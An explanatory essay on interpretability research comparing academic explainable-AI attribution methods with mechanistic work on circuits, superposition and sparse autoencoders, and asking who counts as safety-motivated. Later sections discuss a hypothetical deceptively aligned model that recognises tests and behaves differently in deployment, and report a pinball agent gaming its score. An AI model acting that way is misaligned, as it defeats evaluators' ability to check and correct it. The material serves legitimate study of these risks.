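# Mechanistic interpretability, academic explainable AI, and the count of who does interpretability for alignment

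## Two traditions of interpretability research and the question of who counts

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers of modern AI systems write a training procedure, which produces the rules those systems follow in a form that nobody can read directly.

Two research traditions have tried to fix this. Explainable AI (XAI), the academic tradition, explains a model's decisions to people, mostly with methods that work on an already trained model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside the network. A third community, academics who study the internals of language models, overlaps with both. Some of these researchers do this work because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that understanding models would help prevent one. Their share of the field depends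 heavily on which work one counts as part of it.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The network consists of small units called neurons, and the neurons sit in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not:

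a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier neuron as exciting the later one when the weight between them is positive and inhibiting it when the weight is negative.

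Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and the result is a web of billions of weights that no human can easily decipher.

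A model's developer can print out every weight and activation, but the numbers come without labels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers and concedes that opening the black box doesn't necessarily help.

Examining neurons one at a time only partly explains a network, because some neurons respond to several different things. InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, contains one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them represents 25 possible relationships at once. Olah and his colleagues suspected that networks save space by spreading a property over many neurons, which lets them store more properties than they have neurons. They called this superposition.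 It is geometrically possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

For this reason, mechanistic researchers usually look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents as a direction, whereas in explainable AI the word means an input variable, such as a pixel or a patient's age.

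Nearly all language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a separate list of activations at each position. Besides layers of ordinary neurons, a transformer has layers of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one and copies information forward from those that score highest.

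OpenAI's researchers traced from end to end how a model trained on Python code performs one small task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer produce two signals, one marking any quotation mark and the other distinguishing single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head looks back past the tokens in between to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, and the model then predicts the matching mark. These few connections still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed without them. A subset of a network that carries out an identifiable computation like this is called a circuit. This result is unusually clean because OpenAI trained the model with the vast majority of its weights forced to zero, whereas each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands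 of others. OpenAI says that its sparse models are much smaller than the leading models and that large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained.

### Three communities

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks well before any of these labels existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. The modern history starts in 2014, two years after a network called AlexNet made deep learning a practical success in image recognition. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what AlexNet had learned and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns.

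Explainable AI took most of its tools from a different idea of the same period, feature attribution, which gives each part of a model's input a score. A saliency map, which Barez and colleagues also date to 2014, estimates how much a classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displays this as a heat map over the image. LIME (2016) perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. SHAP (2017) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and integrated gradients (2017) adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attribution suits a doctor or a loan officer who wants to know what drove one decision. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes explainable AI as a response to demands from companies and researchers for ways to check such systems, especially in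 areas like medicine and law.

Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were building their own community. By 2016 they were publishing close analyses of what language networks had learned about grammar. A typical method was the probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to test whether it can predict, say, a word's part of speech from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The community's workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL gave the subject its own track at the main conference in 2020.

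The mechanistic tradition began with image models. In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to work out how neurons function from their weights. In March 2020, he and colleagues at OpenAI opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, in which they planned to study the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. *Zoom In*, the opening essay, bases the programme on three claims that it calls speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

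Their most developed example was a family of neurons that detect curves. When they optimised images to excite one of these neurons, the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the one tuned to the next angle started. They also set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. They admitted they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

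The Distill series ran until April 2021. Several of the people involved moved to Anthropic, whose *Transformer Circuits Thread* extended the programme to language models that December. An early result, in March 2022, concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, they attend to what followed an earlier A, which helps the model predict B. In October 2023 Anthropic's team addressed polysemantic neurons using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

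When mechanistic researchers turned to language, the NLP community had already been working in the area for five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers as people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, who were often drawn in by arguments about existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many academics never saw them. A count based on databases of published papers will miss much of that work.

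The name also set the newcomers apart, though Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, distrusted saliency maps. In remarks from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalls a senior colleague telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a term that would get such people to reconsider. The term now covers much more than circuits, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings, from a strict causal one to a label for the whole field.

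### The counting question

People sometimes say that safety-motivated researchers, meaning those who work mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI, do most of the interpretability work that matters for alignment. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The closest published statements are more modest. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the mechanistic community accounts for "much of the current growth" in interpretability research. That describes growth, not who does most of the work, and the community's members do not all share one motive.

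Kowalska and Kwaśnicka go much further and describe the mechanistic and NLP communities as united by the goal of AI safety. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe, who instead list social responsibility, curiosity and the wish for better tools as the motives of both groups, and attribute concern about catastrophe to many of the mechanistic researchers. Anyone who accepted Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's description would count nearly every NLP author as working for AI safety.

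An example with invented numbers shows how much the count depends on which papers are included. Suppose that 100 interpretability papers appear in one year, of which 60 come from explainable AI, 15 from NLP interpretability and 25 from mechanistic interpretability. Safety-motivated authors wrote 3 of the explainable AI papers, 3 of the NLP papers and 20 of the mechanistic papers. Suppose also that someone has used the methods in 10 of the 100 papers to find or fix a safety problem in a real model, and that safety-motivated authors wrote 4 of those 10.

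| Papers that count (invented figures) | Total | By safety-motivated authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic only | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Mechanistic and NLP | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| All three communities | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Demonstrated safety use only | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The people in this example have the same jobs, motives and methods in every row, but the claim that safety-motivated people do most of the work is true in the top two rows and false in the bottom two.

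The count also depends on how papers are sorted into communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe call a paper mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic community or the alignment community around it. That rule is sensible for a history of two social groups, but it is close to circular as a basis for counting, because it uses ties to the alignment community to decide which papers are mechanistic, and the count is meant to measure how many of those papers come from people with such ties. Barez and colleagues instead sort papers by content, requiring a work to engage with a model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. An NLP paper that switches off neurons to test their role would qualify, whoever wrote it. If all 25 mechanistic papers and 10 of the 15 invented NLP papers qualified, and 2 of those 10 had safety-motivated authors, the share in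 the top row would fall from 80% to 63%.

Four positions on what should count follow from all this.

One view is that explainable AI counts as interpretability for alignment, because a method that exposes a model's reliance on the wrong evidence makes the model safer, whether or not its inventor worried about catastrophe. Counted this way, the field is large and mostly academic.

Another position counts only research on circuits and features. Its supporters point out that attribution shows which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them, which is a serious gap if the worry is that a model behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons. With the invented figures, this position yields 80%.

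A third position is that the two traditions are one field, divided more by who knew whom than by differences in the work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka already classify mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI. On this view, the pool is again all 100 papers and the share is 26%, the same as for someone who simply admits explainable AI, but there is much less reason to break the results down by tradition.

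Under the last position, only work with a demonstrated use counts. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems largely untested, and they ask whether simpler methods could do the same jobs. OpenAI grants that mechanistic work has so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. By this standard, a saliency map that exposed a dangerous fault would count, but a thoroughly worked-out circuit that nobody has used would not. Only ten papers in the invented year qualify, so reclassifying two could turn a minority into a majority.

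## The case for academic explainable AI as safety research

Academics in explainable AI described their work as a safety measure before mechanistic interpretability had much literature. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) listed safety among the reasons for wanting interpretable models three years before the Circuits thread opened. Its argument starts from the observation that developers can measure and optimise accuracy, but nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or define fairness completely enough for a loan model to maximise it.

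They call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but incompleteness leaves an error of unknown size. An explanation lets a person compare the system's reasoning with requirements missing from the formal problem.

One of their examples is close to a problem that worries alignment researchers. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment, and so pursue a proxy for the real goal. The works they cite on safety include a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues. They also grant that some systems, such as those for postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the system long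 enough to trust it.

### Who needs the explanation

Engineers need to find errors before deployment, and they can miss them if they look only at accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell online newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. Explanations of individual predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about religion, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by newsgroup test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on web pages.

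*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers it. Doctors treat asthma patients aggressively because they consider them high-risk, which would explain why the records showed these patients doing well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat could have withheld the care that kept them alive.

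Regulators and courts need a way to hold someone accountable. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez cite racial and gender bias in loan approval, hiring and face recognition, and serious accidents involving self-driving cars. They argue that methods for examining the systems become essential as such cases reach courts and legislatures.

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the XAI programme to develop explanations for people who have to act on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts deciding which flagged items to pursue and operators responsible for autonomous vehicles. DARPA wanted models that users could understand, manage and trust appropriately, which includes knowing when not to trust them, without losing accuracy. Eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation.

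People affected by a decision also want reasons, and in Europe whether they are entitled to them became a legal question. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to create a "right to explanation" by 2018. Legal scholars disputed that reading because the regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice resolved much of the dispute. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It said that providing a formula is not enough, but that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be.

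Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act separately gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using certain high-risk systems to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect in stages. Neither law prescribes a technical method.

### How attribution methods assign credit

Attribution methods take a model f and one input x and return a score for each feature, meaning each input variable. They differ mainly in how they estimate what the model would have output without a given feature.

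LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, first describes the input in terms a person can read, such as the presence or absence of each word. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing random selections of these parts, runs the model on every copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

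Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps, π(z) is the weight of z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes the features as the players and divides the output among them by the Shapley value:

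φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. A feature's score is therefore its average contribution when features are added one at a time in random order.

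Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule gives additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a base value. A missing feature scores zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so v(S) has to be defined for those cases. SHAP uses the model's average output over cases that share the known values. That average is hard to compute exactly, so practical versions often treat the features as independent. For a model that uses age and employment status, the average may then include unrealistic cases, such as retired ten-year-olds.

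Integrated gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why the gradient alone can mislead. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it accounts for the whole output. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

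IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

To compare the methods, let f = x₁x₂ + x₁, with the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

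The Shapley calculation switches the features from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time. If x₁ goes first, the output rises to f(1, 0) = 1, and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ goes first, the output stays at f(0, 2) = 0, and x₁ then adds 3. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a score of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and x₂ a score of (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

Integrated gradients averages each gradient along the straight line of points (α, 2α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂ + 1 = 2α + 1, which averages 2. Multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives 2. The gradient for x₂ is x₁ = α, which averages ½. Multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 2, gives 1.

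A cruder method, gradient times input, uses only the gradient at the final point. The gradients there are 3 and 1, so the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum (output is 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 |

LIME's scores depend on how it weights the altered copies. If all four combinations of present and absent features have equal weight, the best linear fit also gives 2 and 1, but it predicts 2.5 for the original input instead of 3. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the scores become 2.33 and 1.33. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make a LIME-style fit reproduce the Shapley values. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

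Shapley values and integrated gradients can also give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value, and so sets the output, all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at zero until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

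They did prove that, among methods of its type that use a single path from baseline to input, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal scores to two variables with the same role and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) reached the same method from three further sets of axioms. It adds that every such proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The proofs narrow the choice of method, but they leave open whether users can answer their questions with the resulting scores.

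### The horse classifier

The tradition's best-known safety finding concerns photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that classifies images using statistics of their local patterns. Both had excellent test accuracy.

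The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with the output score and works backwards through the model. It divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a score. For pictures of horses, the neural network's heat map covered the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat map concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source.

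About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, and that the organisers and participants of the image-recognition challenge did not notice the problem for many years. Test accuracy could not expose the fault because the test pictures had the same tags.

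Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to check what the heat maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. They compared the fault to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how machine-learning researchers now use the name for models that rely on unintended cues.

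The neural network also used a shortcut, partly recognising aeroplanes by the padding that engineers add to the edges of images to make them square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. Checking heat maps one by one is slow, so they wrote a program that groups similar ones and presents the groups to a person, and this revealed the problem. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that another neural network trained on the same collection learned the horse shortcut, relying on the watermark.

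A third example in the 2019 paper is closer to alignment. A neural network trained to play a pinball video game scored better than humans. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers, so the researchers watched the games that produced those heat maps. The network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This maximised the score in a way no designer intended, and a real pinball machine would have stopped it by registering a tilt.

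These findings support the claim that attribution can expose faults in models that test well. But they depended on people who could recognise that a source tag was the wrong reason to call something a horse, and the decisive evidence came from editing the pictures. The faults were also in research models, so nobody had come to harm. Layer-wise relevance propagation led the investigators to a real fault even though Sundararajan and colleagues list it among the methods that violate one of their axioms, because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

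### Heat maps from randomised models

A heat map can look convincing without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of the researchers was Been Kim, who had made the case for interpretability with Doshi-Velez the year before, so this criticism came from within the tradition.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back toward the input. Each step destroyed more of what the network had learned, so an explanation of what it had learned should change. In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned nothing about what the images showed, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network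 trained on the correct labels.

Simple gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its heat maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

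For integrated gradients and gradient times input, randomising the top layers was almost enough to scramble which pixels counted for and against the answer. But both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone judging only by eye could mistake an explanation of a useless network for an explanation of a good one.

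*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the tests' results depend on the images and the task. In a photograph with one central object, a trained network and a random one may both produce heat maps that follow the object's outline. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the tests on these images, which removed the original reason for preferring plain gradients.

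Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image classifier and found little similarity between heat maps before and after randomisation. Passing shows that an explanation depends on the model, which is necessary for it to be useful, but not that the explanation is correct.

### What a score lets the user conclude

Many users read an attribution score as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. A rejected applicant with a large negative score for income might conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, again including Kim, proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that this inference can fail badly for SHAP and integrated gradients.

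A function of one variable shows the problem. Let f(x) = x(4 − x), with a baseline of 0. Since there is only one feature, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give it the whole change in output. At x = 3 the score is 3, yet a small increase in x lowers the output. At x = 4 the score is 0, yet the output is more sensitive to x than at x = 3. The scores correctly describe how the output at x differs from the output at the baseline, but they do not show how the output would respond to a small change in x.

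In the theorems, the user is running a statistical test. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that raising income helps or that it hurts. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second description with probability p is right with probability p when it is true and 1 − p when it is false. These two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of using the scores can guarantee a higher total if the scoring method has two properties. The scores must be complete, and when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

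The proof also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size have this flexibility. Attribution does work for linear models, which lack it.

The guarantee concerns the worst model in the family, but Bilodeau and colleagues also reported failures on average, including in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a clinical-trial study that treated near-zero Shapley values as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival. The theorems show that this conclusion does not follow.

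They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This fits the EU court's suggestion well, since telling customers how different data would have changed their result requires that kind of query. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used this method to confirm their suspicion about the source tag. But someone has to know which alteration to try, and nobody had thought of the tag until a heat map highlighted it. Attribution is therefore easier to defend as a way of finding features to test than as proof of what a model will do.

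*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a difficulty when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose income and home value rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, while another produces an equally accurate model that relies mainly on home value. A ranking that describes each model faithfully will then change from run to run, so a stable ranking must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. One solution is to average over many trained models and accept ties. The problem matters most to anyone who wants a general statement about what drives decisions. An auditor examining one particular model can accept a ranking that would change after retraining.

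### Models that explain themselves

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black box models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm to society, and that developers should instead design models that people can understand. The pneumonia case favours her view, because a doctor can read and delete an explicit rule that asthma means lower risk. Lundberg and Lee partly agree, writing that a simple model is its own best explanation.

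There is also a safety argument for interpretable models. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes assessing a model by its maximum deviation, the largest gap between its predictions and those of a trusted reference model. An interpretable structure makes that gap easier to compute, while a heat map for one input doesn't bound it.

Critics doubt that simple models are always easy to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Ribeiro and colleagues note that users can't understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of significant features, even though they can see every weight.

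Another design, the concept bottleneck model, makes a network compute its answer from concepts that people chose in advance. Barez and colleagues point out that such a model loses accuracy when those concepts omit something relevant. They prefer methods that can discover unexpected features when the main worry is a failure nobody has thought of. Rudin's advice is most practical for decisions such as loans and parole, where the inputs are a short table of facts. It is less useful for checking a large language model today, since even OpenAI's sparse models are much smaller than the leading ones.

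### Attribution for language models

Attribution is harder to compute and to interpret for language models. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets, so computing exact Shapley values is infeasible and any practical method has to sample. Integrated gradients needs only a few hundred gradient evaluations for each output, but a language model produces a new output for every token it writes. Attributing a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt yields 500,000 scores, not counting the influence of earlier words in the answer on later ones. Removing words from the prompt may also leave text unlike anything in the training data, a risk that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about mixed inputs in 2017.

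Some academics in explainable AI have turned to other tools. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) took what they call an explainability perspective on large language models in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, and relied largely on mechanistic interpretability, probes and representation engineering. Representation engineering looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to behaviours such as dishonesty.

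In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still consider input attribution scalable and useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing at the token level. They also warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some respond to input changes that have no effect on the model. Within those limits, attribution to the prompt could help a safety team find the sentence that triggered a harmful answer. Researchers now also apply the same calculations to a model's internal components.

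## The case for circuits and features as the safety-driven programme

The horse classifier relied on the wrong cue, and anyone who saw its heat map could tell. Mechanistic researchers who work on safety worry about a harder case, in which a capable model gives good answers throughout testing because it has learned what testers reward, then acts differently once people rely on it. Its answers might all be correct, and a list of the words that influenced one answer would not reveal what the model aims at across all of them.

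### Why good behaviour under test is weak evidence

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) starts from Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Because nobody designs the mechanisms inside a model, training could produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Amodei argues that questioning the model and watching what it does is not a reliable way to check, because "deceit is precisely the behavior we're trying to find". He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable.

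This objection and the case for looking inside models both depend heavily on how well models can tell tests from real use. Suppose a developer cannot tell whether a new model is honest or merely behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test. If a dishonest model would recognise every test, it would pass as often as an honest one, so no number of passes would change the developer's odds that the model is honest. But a model that recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in the rest would pass 50 independent tests in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

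Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment. In ordinary machine learning, developers keep the test set out of training because a model can learn to score well on whatever data it trains on. Training can likewise reward a model for appearing aligned, and examining its internals would provide a check that training had not shaped. He therefore argues that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the output of interpretability tools, since the check would no longer be independent, and that they should avoid using the tools too often while adjusting a single production model, because each use leaks a little of the signal into training.

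Barez and colleagues make a related complaint that the standard safety measures, training on human ratings and red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' aims during training but does not.

Amodei conceded in 2025 that the evidence for deception came from somewhat artificial experiments. He could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely way to get decisive evidence of danger, if such evidence existed.

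### Superposition with three features and two neurons

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Superposition makes it hard to find a hidden aim in a model's activations, and Amodei recalls that it blocked progress for a while when Anthropic's team moved from image models to language models.

Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart:

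v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each arrow stands for a feature, and its coordinates are the activations of the two neurons, which can be negative here to keep the example simple. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to features 2 and 3, so neither belongs to a single feature. The dot product of two arrows, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, is −0.5 for every pair, whereas it would be 0 if the arrows were perpendicular.

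The network stores the features present in an input by adding their arrows:

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃

It reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's arrow. For feature 1 this gives x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, where the last two terms are interference from the other features. Setting negative readings to zero, as an ordinary neuron does, removes some of this interference.

| Features present (strength 1) | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After setting negatives to zero |
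|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature alone is recovered perfectly, two together are recovered at half strength, and three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If the features occur independently, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000 when each is present in 1% of inputs, and in half of all inputs when each is present in 50%.

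Large networks have much more room. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.01, positive or negative. A hundred other features at full strength would usually change a reading by only about 0.1, which the network can tolerate.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the arrows from the activations alone. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original:

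f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the sum penalises feature strength, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers commonly fix the length of each column, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every column long.

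The penalty steers training toward meaningful directions. For example, suppose feature 2 alone produced the activation (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing v₂ rebuilds it with one feature at strength 1. A dictionary containing the neurons' own axes, in both the positive and negative directions, also rebuilds it perfectly, but with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, so the dictionary containing v₂ has the lower loss. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs a strength of 0.95 for a feature whose true strength is 1.

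The autoencoder finds features without researchers specifying them in advance. Researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active, or have another AI system do so. Amodei's examples include a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitation, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei suspects that even a small model has a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

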